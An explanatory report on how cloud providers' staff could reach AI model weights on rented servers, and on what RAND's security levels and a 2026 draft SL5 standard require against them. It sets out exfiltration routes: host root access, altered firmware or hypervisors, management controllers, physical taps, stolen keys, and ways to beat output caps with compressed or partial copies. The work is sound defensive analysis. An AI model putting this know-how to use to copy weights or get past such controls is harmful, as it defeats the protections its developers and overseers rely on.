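# Cloud staff access and the RAND security levels for AI model weights

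## What cloud staff can reach on a rented machine

Cloud companies own the data centers where much of the world's frontier AI runs. A model's developer writes the software and rents the machines, but the cloud company employs the people who repair them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the developers that give up physical control of the hardware in this way. Provider staff, meaning the cloud company's employees and contractors, may therefore be able to reach the model's weights, the most valuable thing on the machine. How much they can reach depends on the provider's server design, which varies a good deal between providers.

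### Why a copy is enough

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the architecture, the fixed plan for combining those numbers, they make up the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US nonprofit research organization RAND, singles out the weights for protection because they are the product of everything expensive about a model: the training data, the algorithmic improvements, and computing that reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids those expenses. To run the model, the thief needs only the architecture, which can perhaps be inferred from the structure of the weights, and processors, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

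A developer's account bans, query monitoring and output filters are part of the service around the model, so they do not apply when someone runs a copy of the weights elsewhere. The developer also cannot recall a copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Size gives some protection, since frontier weights can run to terabytes and defenders can more easily notice a transfer that large. But RAND points out that models still perform decently when engineers cut each weight to 4 bits, so a thief need not take the full-precision version. A trillion weights take up about 2 terabytes at the common 16 bits each and about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

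### Where the weights lie

A model at rest is a set of files on disk. Training also leaves checkpoints, which are saved copies from earlier stages, and RAND warns that some of these survive without anyone knowing they exist. When a developer starts a service, the software loads the weights from disk into host memory (the working memory of the physical server), then into the memory of the accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. Jain and colleagues explain that the weights stay in the accelerators' memory in plaintext for as long as the service runs, because the chips read them again on every pass.

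The same researchers contrast this with training, where the weights change constantly and sit on a few tightly managed clusters. The contrast is less clear in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices on tasks. The machines that generate its attempts are often separate from the machines that update it, so new weights have to cross the network repeatedly. In the system that *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes, the trainer sends about 260 gigabytes to six inference engines after every step, and the network transfer takes about 0.7 seconds for each receiving machine. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports updating models of up to a trillion parameters in 1.3 seconds, with weights sent from 256 training chips to 128 inference chips.

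Designers can choose whether weights pass through host memory during a transfer. In *RLBoost* (2025), each training machine copies the full weights into a buffer in host memory, and other machines fetch them from there. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes direct transfers between accelerators that bypass host memory. Very large weight transfers are normal inside the cluster in all of these systems, so an alarm based only on volume would probably have to be placed where data leaves the cluster.

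### One server, layer by layer

Consider a single server with eight accelerators that an AI developer rents.

The lowest layer is the building, which the cloud company or a landlord controls. Technicians, guards, electricians and cleaners pass through, and anyone in the room with the machine has a chance to pull a drive, attach a device or tap a link. People can get in through jobs that have nothing to do with the machine. RAND cites attackers who posed as overnight janitors and planted keyloggers, which record typing, on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London.

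The server's main board has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to monitor, restart and repair the machine remotely. The provider normally runs it, since somebody has to recover a server that will not start. The NSA (2023), the US signals intelligence agency, and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, warned in joint guidance that the controller works independently of the server's operating system and keeps working when the server is shut down. An attacker who abuses it can disable Secure Boot, the check that a machine starts only with approved software, and can alter data on attached drives. According to SecurityWeek's account of the guidance, the controller's firmware can access all of the system's resources.

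AI servers, including NVIDIA's own DGX H100, have these controllers too. In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, NVIDIA's offensive security team reports 18 vulnerabilities in one widely deployed firmware package. On a machine with Secure Boot off, the team also got from the controller to a command line on the host without a host password. An outsider needs flaws like these to take over the controller, but staff who administer it can use its ordinary functions to control the screen and keyboard remotely, update firmware and change the boot settings.

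Firmware is the code built into the board and its devices, and some of it runs before the operating system starts. Hardware makers or their suppliers write it, and the provider usually installs and updates it. Anyone who can replace the firmware that starts the machine can influence what loads next, and can do so at a lower level than the tools a customer would use to look for tampering.

The software above the firmware depends on what the developer has rented. If it is a virtual machine, the provider runs a hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server among several virtual ones and assigns memory to each. Anyone with root access to the host server, meaning full administrative control of its operating system, can ordinarily read the virtual machines' memory. One of the main threats that *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) lists for models in public clouds is rogue platform administrators who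 use root privileges to inspect raw memory and extract weights. If the developer rents bare metal, it gets the whole server and can run its own operating system without the provider's hypervisor underneath. The provider generally still controls the building, the firmware and the management controller, and it may also keep an administrative account.

Orchestration software decides which job runs on which machine, restarts jobs that fail, and often gives them the passwords and keys they need. Either the cloud provider or the customer may run it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a custom orchestrator that can start a new deployment of a model in seconds. This capability is also a security risk, because anyone with administrative control of such a system could start another copy of the model on a machine they choose, without logging in to the server where the original runs.

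The top layer is the customer's workload, which consists of the model, the program that serves it, and the operating system inside the virtual machine. The developer controls all of this, but it depends on every layer below. Software in the top layer can do little by itself to protect the weights, as Jain and colleagues show with their CloakLM system. CloakLM scatters the weights across accelerator memory, so that someone who taps the hardware or reaches in from a neighboring machine gets only fragments. Jain and colleagues say that it does not defend against an attacker who has fully compromised the host operating system, the hypervisor or the firmware. An attacker who can read the memory map can put the fragments back in order.

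### Why ordinary encryption stops short

Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, and encryption in transit protects data on a network. A technician who steals an encrypted drive, for example, cannot read its files without the key.

To run a model, the software fetches the key, decrypts the weight files and puts the readable weights in memory, because the accelerator has to multiply the weights by numbers derived from the user's request and does this arithmetic on plain values. Keeping them encrypted in accelerator memory would slow every read, an overhead that Jain and colleagues call prohibitive. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that on an ordinary server the weights are in plaintext in host memory and on the links between chips, where the hypervisor, the host operating system or someone with physical access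 can read them. Both work for Confidential.ai, and they use this exposure to argue for confidential computing, hardware that isolates data from the host's owner during processing. But the exposure follows from how ordinary servers work, and the Georgia Tech researchers behind CloakLM describe much the same one.

RAND concludes that encryption alone cannot keep sensitive data from an attacker with physical access. The encryption key has to be kept somewhere, and RAND describes attackers who freeze memory modules with liquid nitrogen, restart the machine and recover the keys left behind. An intruder can also plant a device and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data.

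### Four routes to the weights

Provider staff have four ways to get at a customer's weights.

Cloud staff can log in to the host. An engineer with root access can copy its memory with standard tools, and the session may look like routine maintenance.

Cloud staff can change the software that runs beneath the customer's system. An altered hypervisor, firmware image or management program could copy memory and send it elsewhere. It could arrive in a regular update, without anyone logging in to the customer's server. The SolarWinds hack, one of RAND's examples, went through a single supplier and affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and many US government departments.

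Cloud staff can physically access the hardware. In Hermes, an earlier attack that Jain and colleagues cite, a passive observer intercepted traffic on the link between processor and accelerator and reconstructed a neural network without loss from that traffic alone.

Cloud staff can also obtain keys. Someone with the key to a stored checkpoint can turn any encrypted backup of it into usable weights, wherever the backup is. Other keys let their holder impersonate a customer or pass off a malicious update as genuine. In the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook service, the intruders used one cryptographic key to forge login tokens and get into accounts at dozens of organizations. Many of the experts RAND consulted thought it infeasible to leak terabytes of weights through a side channel, such as a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Size is much less of an obstacle to leaking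 a 256-bit key, which is only 32 bytes long.

Operator access removal means designing hosts so that provider staff have no means of logging in or reading customer memory. This closes the login route but only partly closes the other three. An engineer can't log in and secretly alter one running server, but people still write, approve and ship the software for the whole fleet. A technician at the rack has no console to use but can still physically reach the drives, memory modules and links. The design protects keys in the host's memory, but not keys in a separate management service unless the provider has built that service the same way.

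### RAND's attackers

How much each remaining gap matters depends on who is trying to exploit it, and RAND's 2024 study supplies the usual terms for describing attackers and security levels. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and two insider-threat specialists. The researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, and estimated with the experts how feasible each one is for five categories of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). Five security levels (SL1 to SL5) correspond to these categories, so a system at SL3 can likely thwart OC3. Each level has a benchmark, a list of example measures that would roughly achieve it. RAND offers the benchmarks for calibration, not as a compliance standard, and has not scored individual cloud providers against them. The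 experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) later extended the framework from weights to research know-how and reprinted the attacker definitions unchanged. The figures are rough ceilings for a single operation.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
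|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have far fewer resources but significant access |
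| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most.

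RAND admits that OC3 is an odd mixture of criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. It groups them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures overlap only in part. RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of the AI organization's own research team. A cloud company's technician is not an insider in that sense, and RAND lists vendors with access to information as a separate attack vector. Counting provider staff as OC3 insiders is therefore an interpretation of RAND's scheme, but a reasonable one, since root access to the host may give a technician as much access to the weights as any researcher has.

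Each category also includes, by definition, the capacities of all those before it. An OC4 or OC5 operation can therefore include an insider. A provider engineer who works for a foreign intelligence service, for example, has both access to the machine and a state's money, tools and patience.

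## What the RAND security levels ask about provider staff

RAND wrote its benchmarks for AI developers, not cloud companies. The measures, listed in full in Appendix B of the 2024 study, mostly concern the developer's own offices, laptops and employees. They cover cloud technicians indirectly, as suppliers, third parties, or people who can enter a data center, so readers have to piece together what each level requires of them.

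The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 has also done everything listed for SL1, SL2 and SL3. A measure generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against. An attack counts as plausible if the experts gave a single operation a better than 20 percent chance of success. They rated bribery infeasible for OC1 and OC2 but likely to work for OC3, and consistent with this pattern, most measures that concern provider staff start at SL3.

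### SL1 and SL2: the cloud as a safe place

At the two lowest levels, using a standard cloud data center helps the developer meet the requirements. Under SL1, the developer keeps most copies of the weights with standard cloud providers, whose guards keep strangers away from the servers. The developer also encrypts the weights in storage and whenever they cross an untrusted network, and logs which account accessed them and when. This is sensible advice for a small company, which would struggle to guard a building as well as a large cloud provider does.

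SL2 calls for guarded data centers that admit only authorized people, and RAND treats any standard cloud provider as meeting that requirement. This doesn't keep out the provider's technicians, because they are authorized. The developer also has to use stronger encryption and put all its keys in a key management system, but SL2 doesn't specify who runs that system. The only SL2 measure that could apply to provider staff is a vendor review, in which the developer's security team checks that each new supplier's security standards comply with the developer's own.

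RAND acknowledges that the SL2 threat model excludes insiders, even though they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer could meet SL2 even if a provider engineer had root access to the host and could copy its memory. Insiders are excluded because OC2 is defined as a lone outsider who starts with no access.

### SL3: defending against insiders

SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, and RAND advises developers at this level to assume that attackers already have unexpected access. Several of the measures apply to the cloud.

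Weights held with a cloud provider should be on a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data. RAND's example is AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for US government work, as opposed to standard AWS. A device that stores weights, or the keys that protect them, should not also run less secure applications or be shared with other organizations. Cloud customers commonly share machines, but a developer that rents whole servers can meet this requirement fairly easily. Neither measure does much about the provider's own staff, because the technicians who maintain shared servers also maintain the dedicated ones. A dedicated server only removes the risk of attack by other customers on the same machine.

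The requirements for the building are also stricter. Every route from a public space to the machines should pass through at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards should sweep the premises for intruders, perhaps hourly, and for unauthorized devices, perhaps monthly. RAND wants the developer or a high-end professional security service to handle all this, rather than the building's owner. Cloud companies often own their buildings, so read literally, this could rule out the usual arrangement. RAND was probably thinking of ordinary landlords, since it relies on cloud providers' guards at lower levels.

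SL3 also stops authorized users from reading the weights directly, since anyone who can read them can copy them. People who work with the weights have to go through a software interface that makes copying difficult. RAND describes three ways to build one:

- The security team approves a small set of functions, such as one that takes in text and returns the model's answer. The functions have to be hard to abuse. One that returns a single weight on request would fail, because a user could call it over and over until they had the whole model.
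- Users run any code they like in a secure environment, but only a small amount of data can leave it.
- Engineers work freely with the weights on a computer that has no network connection, in a room where no storage device goes in or out.

These constraints apply to every copy of the weights, which most naturally includes the copy in the memory of a rented server. On that reading, a technician with root access to the server has the kind of access that the developer's most trusted researchers have given up.

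RAND also limits how many people may have each kind of access. Up to 100 may run their own code under an output limit, up to 50 may work with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Someone with root access to a running host can copy the weights, so a provider that gives root to a maintenance team of 30 exceeds the limit of 20 even before any of the developer's employees are counted. RAND presumably set these limits with only the developer's staff in mind, but a copy made by a contractor does the same damage.

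SL3 also requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code, and nobody should be able to bypass this by forcing a change through or editing the files directly. RAND's definition of a sensitive interaction includes any code or configuration file that affects the system's security, and a hypervisor or a firmware image seems to fit. The developer also keeps a protected reference copy, or "gold image," of all software that matters to the security of the weights, and frequently compares the running software with it. A developer can do this for its own virtual machine, but it has to trust the provider about the hypervisor unless the hardware supports attestation, a signed report that proves to a remote party which software a machine is running.

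Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each deliberate full copy of the weights, such as one made to set up a new data center. If the provider runs the orchestration software that starts new copies of a model, the provider's administrators may be able to skip this approval.

The requirement for suppliers is stronger at SL3. If a supplier's employees, code or services could access sensitive materials, including the weights, the developer has to confirm that the supplier's security is commensurate with its own. SL3 also includes background checks for all of the developer's employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. This seems to imply that a provider should screen technicians who can access the weights in much the same way, though RAND does not say so explicitly.

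The list of access controls also includes the line "No third-party service has access to the weights." RAND does not define "third-party service" or "access," but the line is easier to interpret alongside the SL4 and SL5 measures.

### SL4: physical separation and hardware controls

SL4 is meant to defend against state attackers. At this level, RAND no longer relies on software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so many of the new measures are physical.

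The developer keeps weights only in a protected setup that is physically separate from the outside world except for a few well-defined connections. The setup can be a single machine or a whole data center. If it is a data center, the restrictions apply at the data center's boundary. RAND suspects that standard cloud service cannot provide this, though "a more boutique service" might. It also says that any cloud arrangement without at least a separate room for the developer's hardware is not secure enough, because a nearby eavesdropping device might pick up signals that the machines give off.

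Inside the setup, the developer removes communication hardware the machines do not need, such as Wi-Fi modules and speakers, and takes out the USB ports or fills them with epoxy. Every connection to the outside passes through simple, specialized hardware that cannot run arbitrary code and handles only requests to the model, plus training if necessary. RAND does not discuss the baseboard management controller, the small computer through which a provider repairs a server remotely. But a provider's remote management network is a general-purpose connection with extensive control over the machine, so it probably could not cross the boundary of an SL4 setup.

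SL4 is also the first level at which RAND asks for confidential computing. The protected environment in the chip must resist physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside that environment and never leave it. The environment may run only signed code that auditors have examined in advance, and this code may output only the model's response. If a system met all these conditions, a technician with root access would find only encrypted data. RAND noted in mid-2024 that confidential computing on AI accelerators was immature and did not yet protect against physical attacks. It included the measure anyway because the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important.

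Physical access becomes much harder at SL4. Guards and digital systems cover every route to the protected setup, so that even two people together can't get in without someone else's approval. The developer logs every entry and bans phones, laptops and USB sticks from the area. In an ordinary data center, one technician may swap a failed part alone at night. At SL4, even two technicians would need someone else's approval to enter. Parts fail regularly in large clusters, so this rule would make routine maintenance slower and more expensive.

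Two-person approval of code includes a waiting period, for example 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the weight interface. Otherwise, an intruder who had taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve a malicious change overnight.

The personnel measures come in two tiers. Anyone with access to the developer's internal systems is covered by a program comparable to the one the US government requires for handling classified data. For people with direct access to the weights, RAND's model is the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. RAND also suggests occasional integrity tests, mostly because they seem to deter misconduct.

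Finally, the developer has a clear policy that never allows third parties access to the weights or the protected setup. Employees know where to report a suspected breach, which can be to the FBI if a senior official of the organization is involved.

### SL5: nobody works alone

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Its SL5 measures are fairly brief, and a 2026 draft standard has added to them.

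Nobody, however senior or trusted, may interact with the system without other authorized people present. Several armed guards protect the area at all times. Staff inspect the devices on the isolated network frequently, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden bugs. At a cloud company, every repair would have a witness, and somebody would later check the machine.

Keys have to be irrecoverable. If the developer loses the password or security key that unlocks the weights, the data are permanently lost, because there is no backup route and no way to escalate a request for access. Businesses normally want a cloud provider to be able to restore lost keys, but a support team that can do this can also give a customer's key to somebody else, willingly or under pressure.

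The developer also gives physical protection and counterintelligence support to its senior officials and to people with access to sensitive materials, so that attackers are less likely to threaten or extort them. RAND was writing about the AI organization's own people, but a cloud technician with the same access would be just as useful to an extortionist and probably easier to approach.

RAND offers the option of storing the weights on a completely isolated network or in a new kind of hardware security module. These modules are tamper-resistant devices that normally hold a cryptographic key and use it without revealing it. The new version would hold the whole model, answer queries and allow limited fine-tuning, but have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no existing device like this. It expected developers to use such devices for all production work, including on-premises deployment,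 where a separate organization runs the model in its own facility.

### Is a cloud host a third-party service?

Frontier developers run much of their work on rented machines. If renting a machine gives the cloud company "access" in the sense of the SL3 requirement, a developer cannot reach SL3 on rented machines, however carefully the provider treats its customers' data.

On the strict reading, a provider has access to the weights if it is able to read them, whether through a staff login or by sending altered software to the host, even if nobody has ever done so. Any such provider fails SL3. This is close to how security engineers normally use the word, since they would say an employee with permission to open a file has access to it even if they never open it. It also fits RAND's description of attacks through vendors with access to information, which gives examples ranging from the code-hosting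 site GitHub to outside experts who help configure servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in their follow-up on research know-how, name cloud service providers among these vendors. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post about one developer's safety policy, starts from a similar premise, that weights are at most as secure as the company whose computers hold them.

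Under the narrower, functional reading, a provider counts as a third party with access only if its staff can in practice read the weights. A provider whose staff have no login, no way to read memory and no key would not count, even though it houses the machine.

The best evidence for the functional reading is in the neighboring measures. At SL3, RAND tells developers who use a cloud provider to choose something like AWS GovCloud. GovCloud is a third party's service, so the advice would make no sense if keeping weights with a cloud company by itself violated SL3. The strict reading could still allow a provider to store files encrypted with a key it does not have, but the advice appears to cover more than storage. In the same group of measures, RAND mentions separate copies for training, research and production, and a production copy has to be decrypted to run.

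The supplier measure supports the same conclusion. RAND requires commensurate security from any supplier whose employees could access sensitive materials, and it explicitly includes the weights among those materials. RAND would have no reason to mention the weights if no supplier's employees could ever access them at SL3. At SL4, RAND bans third parties from the protected setup but also suggests that a boutique cloud service might be able to provide one. Both can be true only if the boutique provider's staff stay out of the setup or do not count as third parties. At SL5, RAND allows another organization to house the hardware, as long as that organization cannot extract the model.

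The functional reading therefore fits the document better. The SL3 line appears among rules about who may use which interface to the weights, so RAND may well have meant outside software, such as a debugging or monitoring service that a developer connects to its model. This is a guess about intent, and a cautious developer might still prefer the strict reading, because a provider that can change the host's software can undo its own restrictions.

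The two readings lead to different results only for some designs. A provider fails under both if its engineers keep root access and promise not to use it, or if its contracts forbid access but nothing technical prevents it. A system that met all of RAND's conditions for confidential computing would pass under both. The results differ for a host that staff cannot log in to but whose software the provider still writes and updates, which passes under the functional reading and fails under the strict one. Temporary access, which some providers grant for repairs, is harder to classify. Under the functional reading, the result would depend on who approves the session and whether the engineer can see memory during it.

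The ambiguity hardly matters for cloud providers whose staff keep root access. That access already conflicts with the SL3 rule against direct read access, and very likely with the limit of 20 people who can copy the weights.

RAND never names operator access removal and doesn't require it at any level. The closest measure is the SL3 requirement that code that handles the weights should offer only simple forms of access and expose as little as possible to attackers. At SL4, devices with sensitive access should run a much-reduced operating system, such as Bottlerocket, a minimal system for running packaged applications. A host without a staff login would fit the intent of these measures and help a developer meet the SL3 rules on reading and copying. It would help less at SL4, where RAND wants hardware to enforce the critical restrictions.

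### How long a copy takes

Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data center, a provider engineer could copy them in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

At SL4, hardware limits how much data can leave the protected setup, for example with very low-bandwidth cables. RAND suggests a total limit of 5 percent of the weights' size per year across all connections, though it says the threshold needs more research. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, so a full copy would take 20 years.

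However, a thief can need much less data than the full weights take up on disk. A 4-bit copy is enough. Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the network into parts and uses only some of them for each word. Even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND makes these points in its discussion of SL3, but they apply equally to the SL4 limit. The table assumes that the original model uses 16 bits per weight.

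| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 10 Gbit/s | Time at 50 GB per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights at 16 bits | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 20 years |
| All the weights at 4 bits | 250 GB | 3 minutes | 5 years |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits | 62.5 GB | 50 seconds | 15 months |

RAND advises assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the size in memory, and preferably smaller still. For the 1-terabyte model, this means planning for 100 gigabytes or less. A 5 percent limit would then allow 5 gigabytes a year, so the 100-gigabyte version would again take 20 years.

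Limits this tight also restrict legitimate use. Fifty gigabytes a year averages about 1,600 bytes per second, or roughly 400 tokens of plain text per second shared by all users of a setup. A 5-gigabyte limit would allow about 40 tokens per second. A busy service would need many protected setups, each with its own copy of the model, and RAND applies the limit to each setup. An attacker with a foothold in 20 of them could take a different 50-gigabyte slice from each and have the full terabyte in a year.

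SL3 has a looser version of the same idea that covers only some ways of using the weights. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each take out 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. One dishonest researcher would need more than 80 years to remove 1 terabyte. All 50 accounts together would need 20 months, or five months for the 4-bit version. That rate is far above the total of 1 percent a year that the same passage gives as an example, so the quotas make sense only for much larger models or far fewer researchers.

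How well an output limit protects against provider staff depends on who controls the limiter. An engineer with remote root access to the server cannot speed up a slow cable, but a technician in the room can replace it, or plug in a drive and carry the weights out. The provider's staff normally install and repair the cables, so the limit protects against them only if nobody can reach the hardware alone.

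### Where the experts disagreed

The experts argued heatedly about these output limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful for preventing theft, with little effect on legitimate work. Others said they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Based on the arithmetic above, both sides seem to have had a point, because text is small enough to fit through a narrow connection, but a popular service produces a great deal of it.

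The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2. On SL3 they differed over details, with some wanting slightly more security and some slightly less. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5, with views ranging from the SL3 measures being enough to stop every kind of attacker to no system ever being a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. Measures that would do a lot of harm to productivity, collaboration and culture were the most controversial.

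The experts were also split on how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts the number sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that restricted interfaces make the number less important, because they let people use the weights without being able to copy them. The same reasoning applies to cloud staff, since a large group of technicians who cannot read memory may be less dangerous than a few who can.

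Experts agreed far more about confidential computing, the one measure that would hide the weights from the provider's administrators. Many independently raised it as the next strategic step, although the technology was not ready for production when RAND asked them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a related split among experts they consulted about protecting research know-how. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, such as shielded facilities, were necessary or worth the cost, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The study did not change the 2024 levels for weights, so those remain the reference for judging a cloud host. But there is much less consensus behind a judgment that a host falls short of SL4 or SL5 than behind one about SL3.

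### Seven tests for a cloud host

The seven tests below are an interpretation of RAND's measures, limited to what provider staff could do or what would stop them. RAND provides no checklist for cloud hosts, and it has not endorsed these tests or applied them to any provider. The levels in the table follow the functional reading of the third-party rule.

| Test | To pass | First applies at | Basis in the benchmarks |
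|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Login and memory | Provider staff cannot log in to the host or read customer memory | SL3 | No third-party access; no direct read access |
| 2. Host software | No one person can change the host's software or firmware | SL3 | Two people approve sensitive code; SL4 adds a waiting period |
| 3. Dedicated equipment | The developer shares neither machines nor network with less secure users | SL3 | Dedicated devices and cloud network; SL4 adds a separate room |
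| 4. Physical access | Nobody can reach the hardware alone | SL4 | Neither one person nor two can enter unapproved; SL5 adds supervision |
| 5. Encryption in use | The weights stay encrypted while the model runs, with keys the provider cannot get | SL4 | Confidential computing; SL5 makes keys irrecoverable |
| 6. Output limits | Hardware restricts how much data can leave | SL4 | Yearly cap across all connections |
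| 7. Vetting | The provider screens its staff as strictly as the developer screens its own | SL3 | Commensurate supplier security; SL4 adds stricter programs |

Some of these level assignments are debatable. Physical access starts above SL3 here, even though SL3 requires two locked doors or checkpoints, because those don't stop a technician who is allowed in. Vetting starts at SL3 because the supplier measure and the background checks both appear there, but it could start at SL4, where RAND describes the strictest personnel programs.

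The strict reading would move the fifth test down to SL3, two levels below the top of the scale. If a provider must be unable to read the weights at all, removing staff logins is not enough, because the company could change the host's software and restore the logins. Encryption with keys the provider cannot get would then be necessary even against attackers no stronger than a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee.

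A strong result on one test does not make up for a failure on another. RAND warns that investing against one kind of attack leaves the others open. If a host has excellent encryption but careless physical security, an attacker would target the physical security. The benchmarks let a developer reach the same goal in a slightly different way, so a provider can pass a test with a measure that RAND did not list, as long as it stops the same people from doing the same thing.

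Passing all seven tests would not put a system at SL4. The developer is responsible for most of the measures at that level, including the size of its security team and its four independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if the others fail completely. A failed test is more informative, because the developer usually can't do much about it other than persuading the provider to change the design or moving the weights elsewhere.

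## What the 2026 draft SL5 standard adds

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes SL5 measures in much more detail than RAND does. It is meant to give frontier developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which they could activate within six months of deciding to. The draft matters for cloud staff because its site-entry rules apply to everyone, whoever employs them.

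The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that started in March 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, participants include AI developers, data center operators, chip companies and government representatives. Thiergart and colleagues thank, among others, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, and the security chief of Fluidstack, a GPU cloud (a company that mainly rents out AI accelerators). Nobody on the list is listed as currently working at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, the three largest cloud companies. The list is provisional, and being on it does not imply endorsement.

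The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay keeps the catalog's text, fills in its blanks and adds guidance. For example, one NIST control allows unescorted access only to people with certain clearances or authorizations, and leaves a blank for each organization to specify which. Thiergart and colleagues fill in that blank with the highest of their own five staff tiers.

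Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programs. The complete overlay will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information, so it may include rules that the draft lacks. A working web copy, which is not an official release, was updated on June 4, 2026 but kept the same version number (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About*). The draft has no official force, but NIST (2026) put it on the agenda of a workshop on AI data center security, next to a RAND standard for SL3.

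### The Weight Enclave

A developer following the draft first builds an "SL5 Network" with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. This network can include several sites, including offices in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. It contains Weight Enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for machines that need the weights to train the model, run it or study its internals. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves.

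Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and the accelerators check the signatures themselves. The draft also bans interactive coding environments in enclaves. Letting an engineer log in to a host and run arbitrary commands would defeat the purpose of these rules, but none of the draft's controls deals with such logins directly.

Under the draft, as at RAND's SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave, but Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the exact cap. They note that a cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. To reduce that output, a developer could remove the model's reasoning text before its answers leave, or have the model send short experiment plans for weaker models outside the boundary to carry out.

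Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. This would severely constrain reinforcement learning, which constantly transfers new weights between machines, so all those machines would need to be in the same enclave. Drives also bring people back into the process, since somebody has to carry a full copy of the weights, and that copy's safety then depends largely on who can get the key.

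The SL5 Network has no publicly accessible parts. It is intended mainly for developers whose best models do AI research internally. A rented host that serves a model to customers over the internet could not meet the draft as written, however little access the provider's staff had.

### Rules for people on the site

All SL5 Network hardware sits in "Red Zones," sealed rooms built to some of the rules that US intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive information. People enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from following them in, and they may not bring wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

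Only top-tier staff may enter unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and people one tier below the top, needs a continuous escort from the top tier, and the site logs everything they do. The draft does not fully settle whether both authorized people must come from the top tier. If they must, a technician without top-tier clearance who comes to replace a failed accelerator needs two top-tier staff present, mainly to watch. An escort also needs to know enough about the hardware to recognize a suspicious repair.

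The five tiers, called Sensitivity Levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), range from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

| Tier | Screening | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and basic checks; SenL-1 repeats them every 18 months | Sign a confidentiality agreement and acknowledge monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Report foreign contacts; accept limits on second jobs |
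| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and their references | Acknowledge dual authorization; report travel |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Follow special rules for custodians; accept restrictions after leaving |

Monitoring also increases with the tier. Staff in the lowest tier undergo periodic criminal record checks and account audits, while at SenL-5 the organization closely watches what people do on the restricted systems. The insider threat program brings together security, legal and human resources staff, who can suspend someone's access if warning signs appear.

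Even among people allowed into the room, two must approve sensitive commands, and for operations on the weights at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. The draft calls for technical enforcement, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person knows all of it. Thiergart and colleagues consider this especially important because private vetting may fail to identify a sophisticated adversary's agent.

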